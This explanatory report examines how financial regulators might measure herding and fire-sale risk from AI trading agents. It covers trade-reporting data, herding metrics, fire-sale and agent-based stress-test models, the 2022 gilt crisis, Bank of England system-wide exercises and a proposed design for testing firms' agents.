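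In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked common definitions and comparable data. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, reported in March 2025 that firms were using AI to support algorithmic trading, automated advice and investment research. Neither report estimates how much money AI agents control.

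In all of these surveys, firms report on their own systems, so the surveys would miss an agent that a customer connects to a bank or brokerage account. Barr said major banks had already found agents of this kind.

### How concentrated are the suppliers?

Many financial firms buy AI from the same few companies. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of firms used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google, 35% from Anthropic and 15% from DeepSeek, so the average firm used nearly two of these four suppliers. The survey does not show which model, if any, influenced a firm's trades.

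British figures instead measure concentration by the top three suppliers' share of the providers that firms named. In the 2024 survey, that share was 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). By 2026 the cloud share was 79%, according to DIGIT.

When firms name their suppliers, one company's share of the mentions can understate how many firms depend on it. Suppose ten firms use the same large model supplier, and each also uses two small suppliers that no other firm uses. The large supplier gets only 10 of the 30 mentions, or 33%, even though its failure would affect all ten firms.

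Some dependence is also hidden inside other companies' products. A bank might name a software vendor as its supplier without knowing whose foundation model the vendor uses. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 British survey and 53% of those that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, 凤凰网 reports.

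Even a complete list of suppliers would be a poor guide to which AI agents might trade at the same time. One model might help 80 banks write code and never affect an order, while another manages £50 billion for four funds with the same loss limit. The second could cause a fire sale, but the first would look far more dangerous on the list because more firms use it. In Kohli's simulations, concentration among suppliers mattered mainly when one of them failed. Supplier counts are therefore more useful for planning for outages and faulty updates, which are the main concern of rules for critical suppliers.

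### What trading records contain

Regulators can find out who traded from transaction reports, without relying on surveys. In the EU and Britain, investment firms report their trades in shares, bonds and many derivatives to the regulator by the end of the next working day. If an algorithm made the firm's investment decision, the report includes a code for that algorithm. The report also identifies the person or algorithm responsible for carrying out the trade.

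Each firm creates its own codes for its algorithms. It must give each algorithm a different code and use that code consistently, but the code does not reveal how the algorithm works. If two firms buy the same AI agent, it will have a different code at each firm.

US regulators use the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that the SEC ordered after the flash crash of 2010. Brokers and exchanges report every order in US shares and listed options, from receipt through any changes, cancellations and trades. The database has no standard code for the algorithm behind an order. It also leaves out futures, the market where the large sale on the day of the crash took place.

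Banks keep inventories of their models as a basic part of the risk management that US and British regulators expect. An inventory typically describes each model's purpose, limitations and test results. FMSB notes that the regulators' guidance applies to AI as well as older methods. But each bank keeps its own inventory, and the guidance does not cover many hedge funds and trading firms.

| What a supervisor wants to know | European trade reports | US audit trail | Bank's model inventory |
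|---|---|---|---|
| Who sold, how much and when? | Yes | Yes, for shares and options | No |
| Did an algorithm make the decision? | Often | Not reliably | Only in general terms |
| Which orders did traders cancel? | No | Yes | No |
| Which foundation model did the agent use? | No | No | Perhaps |
| What were the agent's instructions that day? | No | No | Rarely |

### What a supervisor could infer from a sudden fall

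Suppose a share drops 4% between 10:00 and 10:05. European trade reports show that three firms sold £100 million of it in those five minutes:

- Firm A sold £40 million under the algorithm code A17.
- Firm B sold £25 million under the code B03.
- Firm C sold £35 million and named one of its traders as the decision-maker.

The supervisor can see that the three firms sold together and that algorithms made at least £65 million of the sales. With several months of reports, it could also check whether A17 and B03 usually sell in the same minutes, and so calculate the correlation that Gong proposes.

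Regulators cannot tell from the reports whether A17 is an AI agent or a formula from the 1990s. A17 and B03 might be either the same vendor's product or unrelated programs that reached the same volatility limit. Firm C's trader might have accepted an AI agent's recommendation with one click, but the sale would look like a human decision.

A fund's own algorithm can be even harder to see, because fund managers generally do not file these reports themselves. If a fund's agent sends an order to a broker, the broker's report identifies the client but not the client's algorithm.

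To learn more, the supervisor would have to ask each firm for its agent's instructions, inputs and model version. That works for three firms but would be slow for three hundred, and some might not have kept the records. DIGIT reports that only about half of firms in the 2026 British survey said they monitored their AI systems on an ongoing basis. Without the missing labels, regulators also can't calculate Kohli's fragility index, which requires the agents' combined trades.

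### How to measure herding from trades

Economists have measured herding among professional investors for decades. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so the market as a whole cannot sell more than it buys. Economists therefore test whether the members of one group, such as pension funds, trade on the same side more often than chance would explain.

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) introduced the most widely used measure in *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices*. For one share in one period:

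Herding = |*B* / (*B* + *S*) − *p*| − *A*

*B* is the number of funds that bought the share on balance, and *S* is the number that sold it. *p* is the proportion of buyers across all shares in the same period. *A* is the gap that would arise by chance if the funds decided independently.

Suppose 14 funds bought a share and 6 sold it, while purchases and sales were equally common across all shares. The proportion of funds buying was 0.7, compared with an expected 0.5, so the gap is 0.2. If the 20 funds traded independently, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.09. Subtracting this from the observed gap gives a herding measure of about 0.11.

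The original study covered 769 US pension funds and found an average of only 0.027. If half of all the funds' decisions were purchases, about 53% of the funds trading a typical share would be on one side and 47% on the other.

The herding measure cannot distinguish funds that copy each other from funds that respond to the same information. The 14 buyers may have copied each other or read the same earnings report. *Institutional Herding* (Sias, 2004) comes a little closer to separating the two by testing whether funds buy the shares that other funds bought in the previous quarter. But funds that react to the same news at different speeds would also appear to follow one another.

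Subtracting *p* removes any selling that affects all shares equally, which is a more serious problem for crash detection. Suppose a jump in volatility makes 16 of the 20 funds sell every share they hold. The proportion of buyers is 0.2 both for each share and overall, so the gap is zero and the measure shows no herding. Kohli's risk rules cause this kind of selling. A regulator could fix the problem by using the value of *p* from a normal period. If that were 0.5, the measure for each share would be about 0.21.

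The measure also counts a fund that sells £1 million the same as one that sells £1 billion. Many studies use quarterly holdings data, which cannot show whether two funds sold in the same minute or two months apart. Trade reports would solve the timing problem, but a supervisor would still need to know which accounts AI agents control.

### What funds run by AI have done

A few investment funds advertise that AI chooses their holdings, so researchers can study them without special access to data. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds (ETFs) replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed equity ETFs took more than a year.

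Some of the AI-driven funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF saw as a possible sign of herd-like selling. But turnover includes purchases as well as sales, so it could rise at two funds even if one was buying what the other sold. The funds were also few and small, and they predate today's language-model agents.

*Do AI-Powered Mutual Funds Perform Better?* (Chen and Ren, 2022) gives a different picture of how AI-run funds trade. It found that a small group of these funds in the US did better than similar funds run by people, partly because they had lower trading costs, but did not beat the market. "AI-run" evidently covers both fast and slow strategies, so the label is little help in predicting what a fund would do in a crash.

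### Have AI agents caused any recent market falls?

No investigator has traced any market fall in 2025 or 2026, including the fall of 5 November 2026, to AI agents. In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England connected recent market volatility to energy prices, government debt, and uncertainty about the pace of data centre construction and AI companies' future earnings. This uncertainty about AI companies is not evidence that AI agents were selling.

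The Bank described AI agents as a growing cyber and operational risk. Business Quarter reports that the Bank also warned that autonomous AI could amplify volatility and liquidity pressures, and examined what could happen when several agents respond to similar information. The Bank was warning about what agents could do, not explaining a recent price move.

The announcement of new US tariffs triggered a sharp fall in share prices in April 2025. A few days later, prices jumped within minutes on a false report that the tariffs would be paused, then dropped when the White House denied it. Such an event could make similar AI agents act together, but people and older news-reading programs would have responded in much the same way.

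The lack of a known case is modest evidence that AI agents have not yet played a large part in a crash, especially as so few firms say they let agents trade. It does not rule out a smaller role, because ordinary trading records do not identify AI agents. Investigations also take time. US regulators took almost five months to publish their main findings on the 2010 flash crash, even though one program's large order gave them a clear place to start. If hundreds of AI agents each sold a little, investigators would have to ask many more firms for records of what their agents had read and decided.

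## How system-wide and agent-based stress tests work

Trading records cover only past sales, so to estimate how firms' sales would combine in a future shock, a regulator needs a stress test in which prices depend on what the firms do. Unlike an ordinary bank stress test, a system-wide test estimates what each firm would sell to cope with its losses and how much those sales would cost everyone else.

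Researchers can derive firms' reactions from a formula or simulate them over many rounds. The Bank of England has also asked firms how they would react.

### A fire-sale model with three firms

Fire sales can spread losses between firms that have never lent to one another but own some of the same assets (*Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, 2019). In *Vulnerable banks*, Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015) turned this idea into a model that needs little more than balance sheets.

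The model starts with a holdings matrix, which lists how much of each asset each firm owns. Suppose three firms each have £10 billion of their own money and £90 billion of debt, all invested in property bonds and government bonds. The first two rows of the table are the holdings matrix, and the rest follow from a 5% fall in the price of property bonds.

| £ billion | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
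| Property bonds held | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Government bonds held | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Loss from the initial shock | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Assets sold in response | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Second-round loss | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Under the selling rule, each firm returns to its original leverage, here £9 of debt for every £1 of its own money. Firm A has £8 billion of its own money left, which supports £72 billion of debt, so it sells £18 billion of assets to repay its lenders. Firm B sells £9 billion. In general, a firm sells assets worth its loss multiplied by its target leverage.

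If both firms sell in proportion to what they hold, they sell £9 billion of property bonds and £18 billion of government bonds between them. The price of each asset then falls by:

Price fall = price impact × Σ (asset's share of the firm's portfolio × target leverage × initial loss), summed over all firms

Suppose selling £10 billion of property bonds lowers their price by 1%, and selling £10 billion of government bonds lowers theirs by 0.2%. The firms' sales then lower property bond prices by another 0.9% and government bond prices by 0.36%. The model applies these falls to the firms' original holdings to calculate second-round losses. Firm C loses £0.36 billion, or 3.6% of its own money, although it held no property bonds. A test of Firm C alone would have shown no loss.

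Firm C's leverage is now above its target too, so it starts selling government bonds. If all three firms kept reacting until the selling stopped, Firm C's loss would roughly double, to £0.72 billion.

### Selling to a target or selling at a limit

The example assumes that a firm sells after any loss. Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire Sales, Indirect Contagion and Systemic Stress Testing*, assume instead that a firm sells only when it breaks a leverage or capital limit. Regulators often set those limits, and *Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices* (2019) treats fire sales as an unintended consequence of them.

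Suppose the three firms ignore their targets but must keep debt at or below ten times their own money. After the shock, Firm A has £90 billion of debt and £8 billion of its own money, so it has to sell £10 billion of assets. Firm B is at the limit and sells nothing. Government bonds fall only 0.12%, and Firm C's loss is a third of what it was before. If property bonds had fallen 2% instead of 5%, no firm would have had to sell.

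Firm B avoids selling in the first round, but Firm A's sales cost Firm B about £0.18 billion. This loss pushes Firm B over the limit and forces it to sell £1.8 billion in the next round, which a one-round test would miss.

Losses also depend on which assets the firms sell. If Firms A and B follow the original rule but sell only government bonds, because those are easier to sell, the firms' combined second-round losses drop slightly, from £1.4 billion to £1.3 billion, but Firm C's loss rises by half, to £0.54 billion.

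### What the model found for US banks

Duarte and Eisenbach (2013), in *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, applied an extended version of the model to large US banks. They allowed banks to move only part of the way back to their target leverage each quarter, at a speed estimated from past behaviour. They then applied the same hypothetical shock to every quarter from 1999 to 2016 and calculated the second-round losses as a share of the banks' capital. The result is the product of four factors:

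Vulnerability = size of the banks relative to potential buyers × leverage × speed of adjustment × concentration of illiquid assets

The last factor is high when large, highly leveraged and fast-selling banks hold the assets that are hardest to sell. The index started rising quickly in 2004 and had tripled by 2008. Faster adjustment and more concentrated illiquid assets accounted for 60% of the increase, which a regulator who watched only size and leverage would have missed.

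Duarte and Eisenbach also calculated the index for a hypothetical system with the same total assets and leverage but identical banks. For most of the period, the real system was over 20% more vulnerable than this hypothetical one. A system can therefore be more fragile when a few fast-selling firms hold most of the illiquid assets than when all firms are similar and each holds a small share.

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council used an early version of the model when it designated the insurers AIG and MetLife for stricter supervision. The council decides which non-bank firms need such supervision because their failure could threaten the financial system.

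### Models that run for many rounds

A fire-sale formula takes leverage and funding on the day of the shock as given. An agent-based model, which simulates many decision-makers that follow their own rules and interact, can show how leverage and funding change. The "agents" are simple programs that represent banks and funds, not AI agents.

Bookstaber, Paddrik and Tivnan (2014) built one for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research in *An Agent-based Model for Financial Vulnerability*. According to *Bank Panics and Fire Sales, Insolvency and Illiquidity* (2017), it covers fire sales that start with a loss of funding as well as those that start with a fall in prices. The model has three main types of agent:

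- Cash providers, such as money market funds, decide how much to lend and against what collateral.
- Bank-dealers borrow from the cash providers, lend to hedge funds and trade for themselves.
- Hedge funds use the loans to buy assets and sell when their leverage is too high.

In each round, the agents observe the latest prices and funding terms and adjust their lending or holdings. Their trades set the next round's prices, which change the value of collateral and therefore how much everyone can borrow.

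The funding link can force sales even when prices have not moved. A lender applies a haircut to a bond by lending less than the bond is worth. With a 5% haircut, a hedge fund with £5 million of its own money can hold £100 million of bonds. If the lender raises the haircut to 10%, the same £5 million supports only £50 million, and the fund has to sell half its bonds. A basic fire-sale model leaves out this effect because its firms sell only after a loss.

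Bookstaber and his co-authors found that, in their model, the extent of a crisis depends on how firms react to the initial losses rather than on the size of those losses. This is the main reason to run a system-wide test.

*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2012) uses a simpler model to study where leverage comes from. It simulates funds that buy an asset when it is cheap. These funds keep prices calm if they don't borrow, but when they can borrow, the most leveraged funds earn the most in good times and come to dominate the market. A modest fall in price then triggers margin calls, which force the funds to sell when they would normally buy.

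Tying leverage limits to volatility made the crashes in that model worse, although it looks like prudent risk management for each lender. Low volatility loosened the limits just as the funds were growing, and a jump in volatility tightened them all at once. One-round models can't capture this because they start after the leverage has built up.

In *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2016), Aymanns, Caccioli, Farmer and Tan found a similar pattern of slow booms and sudden crashes, in cycles of roughly 10 to 15 years, with no outside shock large enough to explain it. Making banks adjust more slowly towards their leverage targets greatly reduced the risk. Duarte and Eisenbach's index also rises with the speed of adjustment, and in Kohli's simulations slower trading by AI agents made bad weeks milder. Because these models differ in most other ways, their shared result about speed is more reliable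 than any one of their estimates.

### The 2022 gilt crisis

British regulators had a recent example of such a loop when they designed their own system-wide test. Many UK pension schemes invest through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more gilts (UK government bonds) than the schemes' money alone would buy. The schemes want long-dated gilts because their value rises and falls with that of the pensions the schemes have promised to pay.

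A gilt's price falls when its yield, the annual return to a new buyer, goes up. Suppose an LDI fund holds £100 million of long-dated gilts, bought with £40 million of its own money and £60 million of borrowed money. If yields rise by one percentage point, those gilts might lose a fifth of their value. The fund would then lose £20 million, half its own money, and its lenders would demand more collateral.

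On 23 September 2022, the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point within days. LDI funds across the market faced collateral calls at the same time, and many pension schemes could not send them money quickly enough. The funds sold gilts as a common response to this pressure rather than through herding. These sales lowered prices and led to more collateral calls.

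According to the Bank of England (2024), LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in the first three weeks, when about £12 billion of long-term gilts traded on an average day. The Bank began emergency purchases on 28 September and had bought £19.3 billion by mid-October. Regulators later told LDI funds to hold enough collateral to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points.

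### How the Bank of England asked firms what they would do

The gilt crisis and the rush for cash at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic led the Bank to launch its system-wide exploratory scenario, the first exercise of its kind in the world, in June 2023. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral from both. The participants accounted for more than 60% of gilt trading and, by the Bank's estimate, over 90% of leveraged liability-driven investment.

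The Bank gave participating firms hypothetical market prices for ten business days. In the scenario, geopolitical tensions raised gilt yields by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield that investors demanded on good-quality corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a medium-sized hedge fund failed. The Bank was testing markets rather than individual firms, so it did not give firms a pass or fail.

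In the first round, firms modelled their losses day by day and reported what they would buy, sell or borrow, and why. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to cover firms that did not take part and looked for plans that could not all succeed. In the second round, it told the firms what it had found, worsened the scenario to reflect their combined actions and asked whether they would change their plans.

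The shock created about £94 billion of margin calls on insurers, funds and other non-banks. These firms met most of the calls by pledging bonds rather than selling them. But LDI funds also wanted to rebuild their reserves quickly and asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion, which the schemes raised mainly by selling other assets.

The strain was greatest in corporate bonds. Banks were willing to take on only about £4 billion of them, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. After the first round, sellers had about £3 billion of orders that nobody would fill.

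The firms changed their plans surprisingly little after learning this. With prices lower in the second round, some insurers and pension schemes bought bonds in the second week, and insurers sold slightly less. But banks sold slightly more, and most cut the amount they would take from clients by at least a fifth. About £2 billion of orders remained unfilled. Many LDI managers were following lists of assets to sell that they had agreed in advance with pension schemes, and even schemes with more freedom expected it to be hard to change their plans. Potential buyers said they would need weeks or months to arrange the money and study the bonds.

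The gilt market narrowly held up. Sales were only £4.7 billion, but they used up 70% of what banks were willing to absorb at the scenario's prices. Another £0.5 billion of sales of the longest-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

### What firms got wrong about one another

The exercise also showed that some firms' plans depended on mistaken beliefs about other firms. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo borrowing (short-term loans secured on bonds) to meet urgent cash needs. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund that every bank in the exercise would have turned down. The banks had the money but worried about whether their clients would survive. No single firm's stress test could have exposed this problem, because each plan was reasonable on its own.

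Firms also misjudged initial margin, the collateral that clearing houses demand in case a member defaults. The typical member expected an increase nine times as large as the clearing houses did. Members assumed that margin would jump as it had in earlier crises, but the clearing houses' models already included those crises in their data. Here the mistake made firms too cautious, but in another scenario misjudging margin could leave them short of cash.

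The Bank observes that many firms measure risk with similar methods and recent data. As the crises of 2020 and 2022 drop out of that data, limits may loosen across the system and then tighten in sync during the next shock. The same cycle appears in the models by Farmer and his co-authors.

### The exercise on private markets

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a second exercise, on private markets, where investors buy whole companies or lend to them directly instead of trading shares and bonds on public markets. Its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a five-year global recession. Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026) reports that in this scenario share prices fall 35%, the UK economy shrinks by 4% and inflation reaches 7%. More than 40 firms are taking part.

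The time scale is longer because private loans rarely trade, so a fund can't sell them quickly. Stress is more likely to build up as companies fail to renew their loans and investors refuse to commit new money. The Bank of England again planned two rounds and intended to tell firms after the first how others had behaved. The final report is due in early 2027, according to the Bank's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*.

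A test of lending by AI agents could draw more on this exercise than on the first, because lending mistakes would not show up in two weeks of market prices.

### How far to trust the results

Price impact is the least reliable input to a fire-sale model. Duarte and Eisenbach note that the few available estimates differ by orders of magnitude. In the three-firm example, multiplying price impact by ten would raise Firm C's first loss from 3.6% of its own money to 36%. Duarte and Eisenbach avoid the problem by setting their index to 100 at the start and studying only how it changes. The index can then show that risk is building up, but a regulator can't use it to determine how much capital would be sufficient.

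Data on holdings can also be scarce. *Assessing systemic risk due to fire sales spillover through maximum entropy network* (2015) points out that European regulators collected this data only sporadically in their stress tests. It proposes estimating each bank's portfolio from the bank's size and the total value of each asset. This works reasonably well if banks hold a broad mix of assets, but would tend to miss a few firms making the same unusual bet, as the quantitative funds probably did in 2007.

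Agent-based models need even more parameters, including how quickly each type of firm reacts and when lenders cut back their lending. A researcher who can adjust all of these can usually reproduce a past crisis, so a good fit to 2008 is weak evidence that the model would simulate the next crisis accurately.

Changing the assumed behaviour can matter as much as changing the shock. In *Foundations of System-Wide Financial Stress Testing with Heterogeneous Institutions* (2020), Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues simulated the European financial system and found that it could be either stable or unstable with the same results in ordinary bank tests. Much depended on whether banks let losses reduce their capital buffers or sold assets to protect them. Assumptions also mattered in the Bank of England's exercise, where gilt sales would have amounted to 130% of what banks would absorb, instead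 of 70%, if the markets that banks use to hedge gilts had deteriorated severely.

Asking firms what they would do avoids having to invent their behaviour, but people may act differently in a panic from how they said they would. The fund managers who were wrong about their banks could also be wrong about their own behaviour. Positions also change, and the exercise's main result for gilts was out of date when it was published. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market on the exercise's starting date in October 2023, but a year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a 10% cut in lending to them could lead to as much as £5 billion of additional gilt sales, more than doubling the total in the exercise.

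None of these studies includes a forecast made before an episode that later occurred. Duarte and Eisenbach come closest. Using only data available at each date, they found that banks their index rated as more vulnerable at the end of 2004 later needed larger government rescues. However, they designed the index after the crisis, knowing that fire sales had been part of it, and a single crisis is limited evidence.

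The Bank of England's exercise has had one partial test since, when French government bonds fell. It had warned that leveraged hedge funds could amplify such a fall, as they did, but it had not predicted when or where this would happen. The Bank reported in November 2026 that gilt markets had continued to work well. The methods are better at finding weak points than at predicting crashes, but that may be enough for a regulator deciding where to require larger buffers.

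### People and fixed rules

All of these tests assume that a researcher can write down how a firm behaves or that the firm's staff can describe it. In the fire-sale models, a bank sells assets worth a set multiple of its loss. The agents in the simulations follow programmed rules that stay the same from round to round, even as their situation changes. The Bank of England relied on managers who knew their firms' policies and had time to consult colleagues. Its exercise ran from November 2023 to November 2024 and covered ten days of hypothetical trading.

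A firm that lets an AI agent trade may not be able to fill in the form. Its staff could report the agent's borrowing limit and the point at which a risk overlay would cut its positions, and existing models could handle both. But because the agent follows no fixed formula, the staff could only guess what it would do before it reached either point. Daily prices would also omit much of the interaction between agents that can respond to one another within seconds.

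## Designing and running a stress test for AI agents

A regulator could test the AI agents directly instead of relying on staff's guesses about how they would behave. The tester would give each firm's agent a scenario, record the orders it tried to place, calculate how those orders would move prices, and run the agents again at the new prices. British lawmakers have called for AI-specific stress tests, and the Bank of England is helping to build simulations that could support such tests, but the Bank has not committed to testing the agents that firms use.

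### The British debate since January 2026

Parliament's Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025 and received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six major AI and cloud providers (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). That October, Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee told the inquiry that the Bank of England currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets but would watch for herding (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

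The UK Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, recommends AI-specific stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the tests would help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems. The committee also warned that regulators' "wait-and-see" approach exposed the public and the economy to "serious harm", according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026).

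In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April 2026, Breeden rejected the "wait and see" label but agreed that stress tests were a useful way to study AI. The letter describes scenario analysis of AI investment, AI scenarios for cyber tests and, separately, simulations of AI agents that trade. It sets no date for a test of firms' own agents. When Parliament released the letter on 16 April, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was tackling the problem "to some extent", Reuters reports. She was harsher about the Treasury, which had not yet used its powers to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under financial regulators' oversight.

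In the June speech, Breeden connected the simulations to the Bank's earlier system-wide exercise. She said AI made such work more important and should transform how central banks do it. One possibility was a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system in which a central bank could study how participants interact.

The Bank of England said in its July stability report that its staff were conducting an in-depth study of AI agents in trading and payments. It asked whether regulators had the data, warning indicators and powers to contain the agents' collective behaviour. The Bank also expected firms to give AI more control over trading if it began to outperform older models in the firms' own trials, so a test that finds little danger in 2026 could soon be out of date.

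By October, the Bank was considering AI as one of the options for its next system-wide exercise, according to unnamed sources cited by Claims Journal, one of whom said the Bank had made no decision. By November, Hall was warning about trading agents, Jakubowski reports. Hall's statement to the inquiry a year earlier was about AI then in use, so it is consistent with this warning. In November, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but it wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority, Business Quarter reports.

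### What Project Logos will study

The main official research on the behaviour of AI agents is *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks. The project, launched on 4 June, puts agents built on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with portfolio managers that follow fixed rules.

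The researchers will study how the agents interpret information, divide money among assets and respond to limits over time. They also want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated, whether stress amplifies the effects, and which interventions could change the agents' behaviour. In a project poster, BIS promises a proof of concept and a report with measures of AI behaviour. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has published no results.

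Comparing the AI agents with managers that follow fixed rules could be especially useful. Suppose both groups must sell when volatility passes the same limit. If the rule-based managers sell 20% of their shares in a crisis and the AI agents sell 22%, the limit explains most of the selling. Without the comparison, a researcher might attribute all of it to the language model.

The results will be a limited guide to the danger in real markets. A research agent acting as a portfolio manager does not have a particular fund's instructions, data or borrowing limits. Decisions about how to divide a portfolio are also weak evidence of how agents behave when they react to one another's orders within seconds.

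### Agent behaviour, an AI bust and cyberattacks

Officials use the phrase "AI stress test" for exercises that ask very different questions. The table lists the main British ones.

| Exercise | Shock | Main question | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Logos | Stress in a simulated market | Do AI portfolio managers act alike? | Under way, no results |
| Private markets exercise | Global recession, with a fall in the value of AI companies | Can private markets keep financing businesses? | Under way, final report due in early 2027 |
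| Cyber and operational stress test | Disruption involving advanced AI | Can firms restore their services? | Planned for 2027 |
| Next system-wide exercise | Undecided, AI is one option | Undecided | No decision |

A test of an AI investment bust starts with a fall in the value of AI companies and works out who loses money. People, rather than AI agents, could do all the selling. Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey described this risk in November, saying that markets might overvalue future returns or that profits might arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the Federal Reserve's contacts had raised a similar concern a year earlier.

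A test of agents' behaviour measures how much the agents add to a shock, which can be of any kind, including one unrelated to technology. This differs from a test of exposure to AI investments. A bank with no AI agents could fail the investment test because it had lent heavily to data centre builders, while a bond fund that owned no AI shares could pass it and still have an agent that sold at the worst moment. Regulators could combine the two tests by using a fall in AI shares as one of the scenarios for the agents.

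The cyber test has less to do with how agents trade. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to incidents and restore services. Regulators would learn from a pass that a bank can keep payments running, but not whether its trading agent sells when others do.

### Work in other countries

US work, such as Hansen and Lee's herding experiment and Barr's speech on bank runs, has come mainly from individual researchers and officials. In June 2026, eight members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about retail investors who let AI agents trade for them. In *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, the blogger elmerdata writes that one question concerned similarly trained agents and that the SEC has been silent on the subject.

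In the euro area, the Bundesbank and the BIS's Eurosystem Centre are working on Project Logos. The European Central Bank study by Anand and colleagues suggests that testers should record whether each agent uses a language model or learns by trial and error, because the same scenario could affect the two types differently.

Canadian authorities discussed the problem with more than 50 senior leaders at a workshop in October 2025. According to the Global Risk Institute, one of the hosts, participants agreed that AI could make market behaviour more correlated, but several thought the greatest long-term risk might be failing to innovate quickly enough.

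The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has focused on how firms manage AI. Feedbagel's *FSB calls for safeguards on autonomous AI agents in financial sector* reports that it encouraged boards to consider controls on the risks that AI agents pose to the financial system. The FSB's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption include model governance and testing. Better testing inside firms would make a system-wide exercise easier to run, but no firm can learn from its own tests how its orders would combine with other firms' orders.

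### Choosing the agents

The Bank of England has not published a design for testing firms' AI agents. Such a test could combine the repeated rounds of the Bank's system-wide exercise with the methods used on language models by Ross and colleagues and by Wang and Saxena.

The regulator should start with the agents that could move the most money quickly. One agent that can sell £5 billion of bonds without approval matters more than a thousand that draft reports. The test also needs to include the investors who might buy, and the funds that might sell because of their managers' decisions or fixed rules. The regulator can model how these investors and funds would respond or ask their staff, as it does now.

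If testers selected agents from a list of regulated firms, they would miss the agents that customers choose for themselves. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 22% used AI tools to help with portfolio decisions. Testers could open ordinary accounts with the most popular services and test them on the same scenarios as the firms' agents.

For each agent, the firm would supply a copy with the model version, instructions, data sources and memory it uses in live trading. The firm would also report the agent's borrowing limits and any trades that need a person's approval. The tester should not replace the firms' instructions with a standard prompt. Wang and Saxena cite a stress test in which shared prompts concentrated the actions of trading agents, so a standard prompt could create some of the similarity the regulator is trying to measure.

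### Giving every agent the same scenarios

Ross and colleagues' 64 trading scenarios are a useful starting point. A regulator would add events such as a surprise rate rise, a false headline or the failure of a hedge fund. It would also need some quiet days for comparison, because an agent that sells £1 billion every day is not reacting to the shock.

Each agent should go through the scenarios twice. In one pass, all the agents manage identical portfolios without firm-specific limits, so differences in their orders reflect differences in their views. In the other, each agent works with its firm's real portfolio and limits, which shows how much it would trade in practice.

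The tester can also separate herding from a common response by running two versions of a scenario with identical prices and news. Only the first version shows the agent that other funds are selling. If the agent sells £300 million in the first version and £100 million in the second, it sold the extra £200 million because other funds were selling. If it sells £300 million in both, it is responding to the prices and news alone.

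### An example with three firms and two models

Suppose Firms A and B build their agents on Model X, and Firm C uses Model Y. Each firm holds £10 billion of the same corporate bonds, and every £1 billion of net sales lowers the price by 1%. Each firm also has a risk overlay that sells if the price falls more than 5%. The table shows each agent's average first order in four scenarios.

| | Quiet day | Price falls 3% without news | Rate rise lowers price 3% | False headline |
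|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (Model X) | No trade | Sells £1.0bn | Sells £1.0bn | Sells £2.0bn |
| Firm B (Model X) | No trade | Sells £0.5bn | Sells £1.5bn | Sells £2.0bn |
| Firm C (Model Y) | No trade | Buys £1.0bn | Sells £1.0bn | No trade |
| Net sales | 0 | £0.5bn | £3.5bn | £4.0bn |
| Fall caused by these trades | 0 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |

Across the four scenarios, the correlation between firms' orders is 0.89 for A and B, 0.45 for B and C, and zero for A and C. The average is 0.45, so by the formula for the effective number of decision-makers, the three firms count as about 1.6 independent ones. A real test would need many more scenarios to estimate these correlations reliably.

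After one round, the firms seem to do the most harm in the false-headline scenario. The tester then gives the agents the new prices and lets them trade again. In that scenario, A and B each sell another £0.5 billion, but C finds no real news behind the 4% fall and buys £2 billion. The price recovers by one percentage point, so the firms' trades have lowered it by 3% in total.

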